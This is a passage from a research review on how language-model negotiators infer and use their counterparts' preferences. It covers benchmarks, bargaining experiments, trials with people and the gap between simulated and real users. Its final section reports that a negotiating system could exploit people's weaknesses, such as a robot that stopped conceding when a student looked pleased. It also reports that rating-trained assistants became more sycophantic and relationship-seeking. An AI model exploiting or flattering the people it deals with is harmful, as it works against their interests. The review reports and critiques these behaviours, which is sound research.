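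The evidence for the profiles themselves is weaker. Adding them to an agent that already had a memory of past deals raised its score from 55.3 to 59.0, but Kong and colleagues caution that the size of such a gain may depend on the order in which they added the components. TACTIC scored 63.1 against a simple rule-based negotiator, slightly below the 65.4 of an agent that remembered only the current game. Every language-model agent in the study ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The same team designed both TACTIC and the game, which may have favoured TACTIC. The counterpart in the 20-game test also retained nothing between games, so that test did not measure how TACTIC performs against a counterpart that learns from one game to the next.

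## Experiments that separate knowing the counterpart's aims from using them

A negotiating system can fail because it misjudges what its counterpart wants, or because it uses a correct judgement badly. The final score does not show which happened, so some experimenters test the judgement alone, while others tell the system what the counterpart actually wants and see whether it bargains better.

### Reading priorities from a transcript

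The CaSiNo dataset contains 1,030 human negotiations in which two campsite neighbours divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each person has a private ranking of the three items, and a package is worth 5, 4 or 3 points depending on its rank. In *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation*, Chawla, Lucas and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict one speaker's ranking from the conversation.

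After five messages from that speaker, the best version got the whole order right 63.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% for random guessing and 28.5% for a model that used only word frequencies. On a sample of 100 dialogues, one of the researchers scored 75% and the network 66%. The network had trouble with people who only hinted at their needs or who, out of sympathy, gave away items they valued.

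Predictions of the counterpart's priorities were more accurate when the two sides wanted the same things (68.8%) than when their priorities differed (60.3%), probably because people competing for the same things state their needs more openly. But knowing the counterpart's priorities helps most when they differ, since each side can then give up what it values less.

*NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on 395 of these dialogues. After each round, a model had to state what each speaker wanted and what each thought the other wanted, or answer that the conversation had not yet revealed it. GPT-4, the best model, got 63% right on wants and 58% on beliefs, compared with 91% on both for people. It was right throughout a whole conversation 18% of the time on wants and 14% on beliefs, compared with 75% for people. When GPT-4 had to give the three priorities as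 a single ranking, without reasoning step by step, its score on wants fell from 63% to 20%.

These scores are now dated. A test in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured whether a model can set aside its own knowledge of where an object is and predict where someone else will look. GPT-5 was nearly perfect, while GPT-4o gave the right container a probability of only 43% in one condition. On CaSiNo itself, *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (Cui and Lin, 2026) reports a score of 53.8% for a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, on a measure that favours early correct guesses. Chawla's network scored 48.7%. A 70-billion-parameter model without this training scored 37.3%, so training on the task mattered more than size.

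In all the CaSiNo tests, the model reads a conversation between other people and never has to negotiate. A correct answer does not show that the model would ask the right question, hold back a concession or get something in return. The order of priorities also does not indicate how little the counterpart would settle for.

### Accurate estimates, poor agreements

In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) had six copies of GPT-4.1 negotiate over a sports facility. The copies had to settle five issues within 24 rounds, and only three of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all six parties.

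The method applies Bayes' rule to a party's offers and statements to estimate how much it cares about each issue. A language model reduces each statement to a signal such as "prefers issue A". Each hypothesis about the party's priorities assigns a weight to every issue, and the probability of that signal under the hypothesis is issue A's share of the total weight. If issue A's share is 0.5 under one hypothesis and 0.2 under another, the statement multiplies the odds of the first over the second by 2.5.

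Without explicit estimates of preferences, all six parties agreed in 37% of 500 negotiations. The table compares three ways of estimating them. The error is the average squared difference between the leading party's estimates and the true scores.

| Source of the estimates | Error | Full agreement, only the leader estimates (%) | Full agreement, everyone estimates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers only | 189 | 45 | 56 |
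| Language model's direct guess | 163 | 40 | 32 |
| Offers and statements combined | 159 | 46 | 62 |

The language model's direct guesses were almost as accurate as the best estimates, yet when everyone used them, agreement was no better than with no estimates. Estimates from offers alone had the largest error but led to far more agreements. Konishi and colleagues suggest that their method did well because its errors were similar for all parties. That can't be the whole explanation, because the offers-only method had the most uneven errors of the three. A small average error may be the wrong target, because agreement depended on finding one of three deals, and an estimate can be close on most options and still point to the wrong deal.

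Cui and Lin looked at individual decisions. Their 8-billion-parameter model writes a probability for each of the six possible orders before it acts. It learned to do this from a larger procedure that used such probabilities to plan. The model favoured the right order in 116 decisions, but in 67 of them its action differed from the one a planner would have taken with the same probabilities.

They then replaced the model's written belief with the true order before it chose an action. The choice changed on only 1.5% of turns, and on 1.8% when they inserted a false order. Most turns contained no decision that could change, so these percentages understate the effect. But 1.5% of the 1,054 turns is about 16, or at most 9% of the 181 turns that involved a decision. The model had apparently learned to report beliefs and to choose actions as two separate skills.

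### A car sale with ten terms

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, removed most of the need to guess the other side's aims by telling agents what they were. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, a language model from 2025, negotiated the sale of a car, including the price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. Each side had random private weights for these terms. Its utility was the weighted sum, rescaled so that 0 was the value of walking away and 1 was its ideal deal.

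An informed agent received a list that sorted the other side's preferences into critical, important and flexible. Its prompt also explained how to exploit the list, for example by treating the other side's critical items as leverage and never conceding them without getting something in return. The researchers gave the list to neither side, one side or both, and ran 100 trials of each condition.

Their averages cover completed deals only. The last two columns below count a failed negotiation as 0.

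| Who had the list | Buyer | Seller | Total | No deal (%) | Buyer, with failures | Seller, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14 | 0.63 | 0.36 |

Giving both sides the list raised the total value of a completed deal by only 5%. When only the seller was given the list, the buyer's utility rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The buyer's gain is too large to be chance, but the seller's loss may be due to chance.

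Counting failed negotiations erases the buyer's gain, because more negotiations failed when only the seller had the list. That increase could be due to chance. The seller gained nothing from knowing what the buyer wanted, whether or not failures are counted.

Sellers gave away a lot besides price. When the two sides wanted different options for features such as the model, interior or warranty, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior did not get a higher price in return, as the average difference was less than $1,000.

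In 123 negotiations over sedans, the final price closely followed the first price that either side named and was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price.

### What the agents knew and what they gave away

The agents paid attention to the list. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs from its written reasoning, and counted a belief as correct if it named one of the counterpart's five most important terms and the right direction. Informed buyers passed 70% accuracy by the middle of the negotiation. They had the answers in their prompts, so this doesn't show that they could have inferred them. Before making any offer, one buyer noted the seller's three main priorities and planned to push on the trade-in value and down payment, which the seller cared little about.

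To see what agents did with such beliefs, the researchers compared each offer with the agent's previous one. Concession measures movement towards what the agent thinks the counterpart wants:

c = Σ max(0, d_f Δ_f)

The sum is over the terms f that the agent mentions when reasoning about the counterpart. Δ_f is the change in the offer, and d_f is +1 if the agent thinks the counterpart wants more of f and −1 if less. Own gain measures movement towards the agent's own K most important terms:

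g = (1/K) Σ sign(θ_k) Δ_k

where θ_k is the agent's weight on term k.

Suppose a seller cares most about a high price and a low trade-in value, so K = 2, and believes the buyer wants fast delivery. The seller shortens the delivery time by 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, so c = 0.3. If it also lowers the trade-in value by 0.2 in the same offer, g = (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.1, and the seller has made a trade. If it asks for nothing in return, g = 0. If it also cuts the price by 0.2 and asks for nothing, g = −0.1.

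When agents conceded something, their own gain was usually close to zero or negative. It was lowest for agents who had the list when the other side did not. Sellers tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted, whereas buyers moved away from what they thought the seller wanted.

Part of this pattern would also appear in good bargaining. The measure misses a concession that the counterpart reciprocates two turns later, and it turns negative whenever a seller opens with a high price and gradually comes down, as skilled people do. Cosentino and colleagues have no human scores for comparison. The difference between informed and uninformed agents is therefore better evidence of a problem than the low scores.

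The agents might have known what to trade but lacked a format for proposing it. To test this, the researchers made both sides write a plan before every offer, naming one thing to give up, one thing to demand and the resulting package. They measured how far each deal was from the nearest efficient one, where neither side could do better without the other doing worse. Giving both sides the list had reduced the average distance from 0.084 to 0.053, so the agents made some use of it. When the plans were added, the distance was 0.058 and the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%.

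In one negotiation with plans, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller responded by offering accessories in return for lowering the allowance to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade on its own, but the seller's reduced the allowance that the buyer had asked for in exchange for the down payment.

The main results held for a second model, DeepSeek-R1. Informing only the seller raised the buyer's utility by 0.070 and lowered the seller's by 0.016. Failures did not increase this time, so the buyer still gains when failures are counted as 0. The trade plans again brought no clear improvement. But DeepSeek's buyers were as accommodating as its sellers, so the tougher behaviour of Qwen's buyers may be specific to that model.

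### Guessing the seller's cost

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, report much better results from agents that had to guess at the counterpart's position. Their buyers bargained over goods such as cameras and drones in nine simulated markets. MERIT is a score for the buyer:

MERIT = 1.01 CS + 0.88 NP + 1.10 AR

CS = (budget − price) / (budget − cost)

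NP = (asking price − price) / (asking price − cost)

AR measures how similar the purchase is to the item the buyer originally wanted. The weights come from a survey in which people chose the better of two negotiations. A failed negotiation scores 0.

The "feedback" in the title is mainly a prompt that gives the buyer this formula as its private reward. The buyer doesn't know the seller's cost, so it has to assume one. Suppose its budget is $500, the asking price is $550 and the seller would now accept $450. If the buyer assumes a cost of $400, CS is 0.5 and NP is 0.67. If it assumes $350, they fall to 0.33 and 0.5. A lower assumed cost makes the same deal look worse and gives the buyer a reason to keep bargaining.

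The prompt tells the buyer to estimate the cost "as low as realistically possible". Oh and colleagues did not measure how accurate the estimates were, so the improvement may come from setting an ambitious target rather than from understanding the seller.

The buyer's profit is a fairer test than MERIT because the prompt contains the formula for MERIT. The next table shows the average profit per attempt on a single product and, in brackets, the share of attempts that ended in a deal. DeepSeek-v3.2 played the seller.

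| Buyer | Ordinary prompt | MERIT prompt | Fixed price schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22.5 (99.6%) | 30.7 (99.1%) | 25.1 (50.4%) |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 14.4 (100%) | 24.1 (99.8%) | 6.3 (12.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.1 (99.8%) | 19.6 (99.8%) | 40.6 (67.1%) |

The MERIT prompt raised profits for all three buyers with almost no loss of deals. The fixed schedule raises the buyer's offer steadily from 50% to 100% of its budget, whatever the seller does. It usually lost too many deals, but with Claude Sonnet 4.5 it earned twice as much as the MERIT prompt, so following a fixed schedule can evidently provide some of the benefit of modelling the opponent.

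The best evidence that thinking about the seller helps comes from another prompt, which left out the formula and asked the buyer to consider the seller's lowest acceptable price, the seller's flexibility and the likely effect of the next offer. On single products, this raised GPT-4o's MERIT score from 1.12 to 1.64, about the same as the 1.61 it reached with the formula. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 1.71 to 1.83, against 1.76 with the formula. The study did not test a prompt that set a low target price without mentioning the seller, which would have been a useful control.

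Oh and colleagues also fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, on dialogues that people had preferred. Its score for single products barely changed, rounding to 1.33 both before and after. When the buyer could choose among several products, its score rose from 0.99 to 1.46, but the share of completed deals also rose, from 65% to 93%. The score per completed deal rose only from 1.51 to 1.57. The model had mostly learned to reach agreement, so its higher score is not evidence that it had become better at inferring costs.

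### One price, ten terms and the habit of agreeing

The two studies differ in how easily an agent can use what it knows to choose an offer. When only the price is open, an agent that believes the seller's cost is low can simply offer less. With ten terms, the agent has to find a package that gives up little and gains a lot. The car buyers and sellers saw their own priorities and the other side's only as broad categories, so they could not calculate whether a trade was worthwhile. The MERIT buyers had a formula they could apply to any price.

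A habit of accommodation would also explain both results. Developers train language models to be helpful, and a helpful seller may treat a list of the buyer's wishes as a list of things to offer. The car-sale prompts encouraged this by telling agents that making a deal was important and that any deal above their walk-away value was better than none. The MERIT prompt instead encourages the buyer to bargain hard, since every dollar off the price increases the reward. If the seller has the same habit, a buyer who bargains harder will usually get a better price.

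Other experiments have found the habit too. Liu, Chen and colleagues, who trained a buyer by reinforcement learning, observed that untrained models often gave in within the first few turns or revealed their price limits. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* that frontier models still routinely abandon a contested position after limited resistance. Their comparison models included GPT-5.2. No one seems to have repeated the car-sale experiment with a model released in 2026.

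Accommodation cannot be the only cause, because the gap between knowledge and use also appears where there is nothing to concede. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a coordination game in which two players prefer different outcomes but both do well by taking turns. GPT-4 could state this solution when asked but did not follow it in play. In *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), 16 models that process images and text did not reliably change their behaviour when told how deeply to reason about others. *EnactToM* (2026) reports that several models were much better at answering questions about other agents' knowledge than at completing tasks that depended on that knowledge.

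Training seems to narrow the gap. Hua and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on six tasks, including Deal or No Deal, CaSiNo and Craigslist bargaining. It reached an average utility of 0.627, about the same as GPT-5.2's 0.613. As a buyer, it opened below its target price 78% of the time after training, up from 3% before. If final prices follow the first price named, as they did in the car sale, this change alone could explain much of the improvement in price bargaining.

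Hua and colleagues also had the model write down what the counterpart wanted, choose an act and then predict the reply. This routine helped only when they trained the model on examples of it. Training on the full reasoning worked better than training on the actions alone in every negotiation task they tested. The MERIT prompt worked without training, but with larger models and mostly in negotiations over a single price.

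Of the two skills in the routine, predicting the counterpart's next act was associated with better results, but inferring the counterpart's preferences was not. This correlation does not prove that better predictions caused better deals. A plausible reason for the difference is that an agent that knows only the preferences must still work out how the counterpart will respond to a particular offer, while an agent that predicts the reply already has that information. This may also be why simulating the counterpart before each turn has raised scores.

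## Tests with people and the realism of simulated partners

Most counterparts in the experiments so far were programs, and success with a program does not guarantee success with people. Researchers often call a simulated counterpart realistic, but the word has three meanings. A simulated seller is responsive if its behaviour changes with what the buyer does, lifelike if it behaves as real sellers do, and good preparation if a buyer who trained with it does well with real sellers.

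A simulator can be responsive, lifelike or useful for training without being all three. Two programs that learn together respond closely to each other, but they may develop a language that no person would use. The agenda-based simulator of 2007 followed simple hand-written rules, yet a policy trained with it did well with people. Giving a system an opponent model does not make its training partner more lifelike, so only a trial with people can show whether the model helps outside simulation.

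### OPPA's bargaining trial

Zhang and colleagues tested OPPA with both people and programs. OPPA predicts the counterpart's reply before choosing its own act. In the tests with people, participants divided books, hats and balls with four systems, in 1,000 sessions in total. The last two columns of the table give the agreement rate implied by each side's average scores, assuming that failed sessions score 0.

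| System | System vs. people, all | System vs. people, agreed only | Agreement from system's scores (%) | Agreement from people's scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 4.5 vs. 5.2 | 7.8 vs. 7.1 | 58 | 73 |
| Yarats and Lewis's system | 4.8 vs. 4.7 | 8.0 vs. 7.2 | 60 | 65 |
| OPPA without the regularisation term | 4.7 vs. 4.9 | 8.4 vs. 6.7 | 56 | 73 |
| OPPA | 5.2 vs. 5.1 | 8.2 vs. 6.5 | 63 | 78 |

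Over all sessions, OPPA outscored people by only 0.1 points, the same lead as Yarats and Lewis's system, which has no opponent model. In sessions that ended in a deal, OPPA led by 1.7 points and the other system by 0.8.

The two agreement rates in each row should be equal, so these averages are inconsistent, like those from OPPA's tests with programs. If failed dialogues scored 0, OPPA's lead over people was larger than reported. At 63% agreement, OPPA would have averaged 5.2 points and people 4.1. At 78%, OPPA would have averaged 6.4 and people 5.1. The same correction gives Yarats and Lewis's system a lead of about 0.5 points.

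Zhang and colleagues report no margins of error or significance tests, and do not say how many people took part or how many sessions each system had. If each system had 250 sessions, with failures scoring 0, the standard error of the difference between two systems would be about 0.4 points. OPPA's own score was 0.4 points higher than that of Yarats and Lewis's system, so chance could easily explain the difference.

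Both versions of OPPA in the trial had the predictor, so the results cannot isolate its effect. The version without the regularisation term scored 4.7, slightly below Yarats and Lewis's system. Zhang and colleagues attribute the many failures to people's reluctance to compromise, which prolonged conversations until OPPA reached its length limit without a deal.

They never tried the cooperative version with people, because it exchanged dialogue acts rather than sentences.

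### CollabLLM

For cooperative tasks, the nearest trial with people comes from a different kind of system. Developers usually train language models with a reward for each single reply, which encourages a model to answer a vague request at once rather than ask what the user wants. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead rewarded a reply for what happened after it. During training, GPT-4o-mini played a user with a given goal and continued the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. The reply's reward was its average over these continuations of

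R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success compares the result with a reference answer, such as the article that the simulated user wanted to write. The middle term penalises long conversations, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Another language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1.

In one example, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model assumed that the user also wanted to remove punctuation and common words, and its program was still wrong after the user corrected it. The trained model first asked about such choices, and its program passed every test. An immediate reward for helpfulness would have been higher for the original model's reply because it looked more complete.

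In the trial, 201 crowd workers each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three assistants. The assistants were the original 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the same model instructed to ask questions, and CollabLLM. After at least eight turns, the workers rated the document and the conversation from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Original model | CollabLLM |
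|---|---|---|
| Rated the document good or better (%) | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Rated the document very good (%) | 39.3 | 56.9 |
| Found the assistant highly engaging (%) | 42.6 | 63.8 |

People also spent 10.4% less time with CollabLLM than with the original model, and 15.6% less than with the model instructed to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones.

The abstract reports a 17.6% increase in satisfaction, which seems to be the percentage-point difference between 39.3% and 56.9%. These percentages fit groups of 61 and 58 people. With groups of that size, the difference has a standard error of about nine points, so it is borderline statistically significant. The evidence on engagement is somewhat stronger. The trial had no assistant trained with immediate rewards, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from simulating future turns. Wu and colleagues made that comparison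 in simulation, where simulating future turns led to better documents in shorter conversations.

CollabLLM's simulated user supplies replies during training, like the world model in Deep Dyna-Q, but here the replies are used to score a candidate response. The assistant doesn't consult the simulated user when talking to a person, so the simulated user is not an opponent model. It also knows the goal, which the assistant has to find out by asking. CollabLLM is therefore evidence that practice with a simulated user can help with real ones, but not that a system benefits from modelling the person it is talking to.

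### How simulated users differ from people

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) described direct comparisons between simulated and real users as scarce, but several more have appeared since. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The same agent served both groups and succeeded with 63.6% of people and up to 77.8% of simulated customers.

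Simulated customers were easier to serve than real people because they were more polite and gave more information at the start. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulated customers tended to suggest another approach.

When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6. People compared with each other score 92.7 on the same scale.

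The study also found that τ-bench's measure of success, which checks the final state of a database, often disagreed with people's judgments. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. A trial with real people can therefore still be misleading if a program alone decides whether the task succeeded.

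The people in that study were playing assigned roles, so they could not lose interest in the flight they were supposed to book. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) avoided this limitation by using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in each sampled conversation, a simulator wrote the customer's next message. A language model then rated both the real and the simulated message from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

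The simulated messages were 0.40 points too favourable for customers who did not buy, but only 0.09 points too favourable for those who eventually bought. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated non-buyers, who spent more time considering the purchase instead.

After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered the purchase, compared with 45% of real ones. A seller trained with these simulators would learn that pushing is safer than it is, much as Lewis and colleagues' negotiator learned to hold out because its simulated partner gave in too easily. Chen also instructed the simulator that it could be impatient or uninterested. This cut its average error to about a fifth, but mainly by making eventual buyers too reluctant, so the simulator still could not predict which customers would leave.

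### Whether simulators react as people do

A simulator can match people's average behaviour without responding to a system's choices as people do. Suppose people reject 20% of polite offers and 40% of rude ones, while a simulator rejects 30% of both. The averages match if the two kinds of offer are equally common, but a system trained with the simulator would not learn that people accept polite offers more often.

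Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found a gap of this kind in recorded conversations with chatbots. People who replied pushed back 20.5% of the time when the chatbot had challenged their view and 8.2% when it had endorsed it. A simulator based on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

Whether the chatbot was right affected the simulator's responses more than people's. After a challenge, the simulator pushed back 21.1% of the time when another model judged the chatbot correct and 48.8% when it did not. People pushed back 19.3% and 23.8% of the time. In one conversation, a user made a mistaken claim about black holes and the chatbot agreed. The real user repeated the claim, but the simulator corrected it, although it was supposed to play someone who believed it.

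The result depends on what counts as pushback. The simulator often answered a challenge by saying that the chatbot had misunderstood the request. If all such replies count as pushback, the simulator's reaction to a challenge is no longer clearly different from people's. The problem also varies between models. Simulators based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 reacted to challenges about as strongly as people did, but they pushed back far too often overall.

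An opponent model has to be right about a particular person, which is harder than being right about people on average. In Kirk, Liu and colleagues' *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people each talked to four versions of an assistant and ranked them. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, then played each person from a profile of their background and stated values, and talked to the assistants itself. The simulated group ranked the four versions in the same order as the real group. But a simulated person picked the same favourite as the real one only 32.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. By comparison, the version a real person scored highest was also the one they ranked first 68.8% of the time.

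The simulated conversations also developed differently over several turns. The assistant tended to flatter more in its next reply when a real person became more flattering, but it flattered less when a simulated person did. A rollout with such a simulator would therefore predict the wrong direction of change, and the error could grow as the conversation continued.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites evidence that evaluations with simulated users give poor estimates of an agent's performance and hide disparities between demographic groups.

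### Training with more lifelike users

A more lifelike simulator is worth building only if it leads to better systems. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by training copies of one small assistant with different simulated users. The simulators all used the same 14-billion-parameter model, and the same judges provided the reward.

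Three of them were role-played by a model that was only given instructions to act as a user. The fourth was trained on messages that people wrote in real conversations with chatbots. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one, first on a benchmark of real requests with language models as judges, and then with people.

| Simulated user in training | Wins on benchmark (%) | Wins with people (%) |
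|---|---|---|
| Role-played | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| Role-played, with a real opening message | 59.9 | Not tested |
| Role-played, with a real opening message and varied personas | 61.3 | Not tested |
| Trained on people's messages | 68.4 | 58.1 |

In the human trial, 283 people did writing tasks with two assistants side by side and picked the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the simplest role-played user did no better than the untrained one (95% confidence interval for its win rate, 46.5 to 54.9%). The assistant trained with the more lifelike user beat the untrained one (95% interval, 54.3 to 61.8%) and won 57.3% of comparisons with the role-play-trained assistant.

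In simulation, training with the role-played user raised the assistant's score with that same user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the more lifelike user, this assistant scored only 72.9, ten points below the assistant trained with the lifelike one. Using a larger model for role-play brought no clear improvement, which suggests that a more capable model can write better sentences without behaving more like a person. Using a larger model trained on people's messages did help.

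CollabLLM also trained with a role-played user, yet it seems to have helped people. Suh and colleagues based their human trial on CollabLLM's, but the two projects used different assistants, simulators and rewards, so it is unclear why their results differed.

Suh and colleagues' results also weaken the case for opponent models as the main way to achieve realism. They treat the user as part of the environment, and their assistant does not explicitly predict what the user will do. The improvement came from making the environment behave more like real people.

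It is unclear whether this approach would work for booking or bargaining. Zhou and colleagues tested four simulators built to act like users or people, including one trained on people's messages to chatbots. All four resembled customers less closely than the best general-purpose models, apparently because they had trouble following the detailed instructions for each task. A bargaining simulator would probably need to learn from people who were bargaining. No one seems to have tested whether training with more lifelike bargaining simulators produces systems that do better with people.

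### People who meet the system again

A person who negotiates with the same system several times may learn how it works. Someone who says "I need the hats" and then has to give up a lot to get them may hide that preference next time. Using the opponent model would then make it less accurate. A trial with a single meeting cannot measure this effect, as with the seller who turns firm after one generous offer.

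No published trial seems to have followed people through repeated dialogues with a system that models them and measured how their behaviour changes. The closest is Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues' *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026), in which 66 students each negotiated twice with a small humanoid robot. The robot and student had ten minutes to agree on a shared holiday, including the destination, accommodation, season and activities.

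In one session, the robot used a fixed program to read the student's face. In the other, it used a program that had adapted to that student during a practice negotiation and continued to adapt. Both versions followed the same bargaining strategy. The robot tended to hold its position when the student's face became more positive or more excited, and to concede when it became less so.

With the personalised program, the robot's utility rose by about 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.004 to 0.040. Students also conceded more often, while their own utility did not change significantly. When Keskin and colleagues looked only at first sessions, both effects were smaller and could have been due to chance.

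The program estimated emotions rather than the student's bargaining policy, and each student met each version only once. The trial therefore shows that a system can gain by adapting to a person, but not how people respond once they notice it adapting. Testing that would require the same people to negotiate many times with a system whose opponent model was on for some of them and off for others, and comparing how each group's offers and openness changed.

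### Exploiting weak points

A system that models a person well may use the model against that person. Some negotiation research treats this as the goal. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares negotiation to poker and recommends "generating profits off" an opponent's "behavioral heuristics and weaknesses".

People have weaknesses of this kind. Zhan and colleagues note in their survey that negotiators are often too optimistic, become emotionally involved and fail to ask what the other side wants. They cite these weaknesses as reasons to build systems that help people negotiate, but a system negotiating against them could use the same knowledge to get a better price.

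The robot experiment shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. A student who looked pleased with an offer gave the robot a reason to stop conceding, so people who cannot hide their feelings could end up with worse deals. The students did not lose a significant amount on average, but the most expressive ones could still have done so.

In OPPA's trial, people who reached a deal earned 6.5 points with OPPA and 7.2 with Yarats and Lewis's system, but across all sessions, people earned slightly more with OPPA. Because the averages are inconsistent, neither comparison is good evidence of exploitation.

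A system may also learn to please people in ways that do not serve them. Kirk and colleagues used people's earlier ratings to train two versions of an assistant, one on all the ratings together and one fitted to each individual. On a 10-point scale, the trained versions scored 0.50 higher than the other assistants in the study for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and 0.63 higher for trying to form a personal relationship. People tended to prefer assistants with more of these traits. The study did not measure long-term harm.

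Individual modelling was probably not the main cause, since the analysis treated both trained versions together and people's liking for the individually fitted one was only about 1.5 points higher out of 100. This supports one reply to the objection, which is that exploitation does not require an opponent model. For example, the shaping agent in the prisoner's dilemma exploited its counterpart without one. Removing explicit models would not remove the incentive to exploit people if the developer still rewarded the system only for its own gains.

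Opponent models can also benefit both sides. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) lists several common uses for them, including avoiding exploitation, reducing the cost of negotiating and finding deals that suit both parties. A system's reward largely determines whether it uses its model to help both sides. CollabLLM's reward includes the user's success, whereas OPPA's bargaining reward counts only the value of the items OPPA receives.

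People also care how a system learns about them. Participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues rated methods that rely on what users deliberately tell the system, such as stated preferences and ratings, at an average acceptability of 74.2 out of 100. Methods that infer things without asking averaged 52.5. Participants rated the use of physiological responses and psychological characteristics among the least acceptable. These are the kinds of information a system would need to find a person's weak points.
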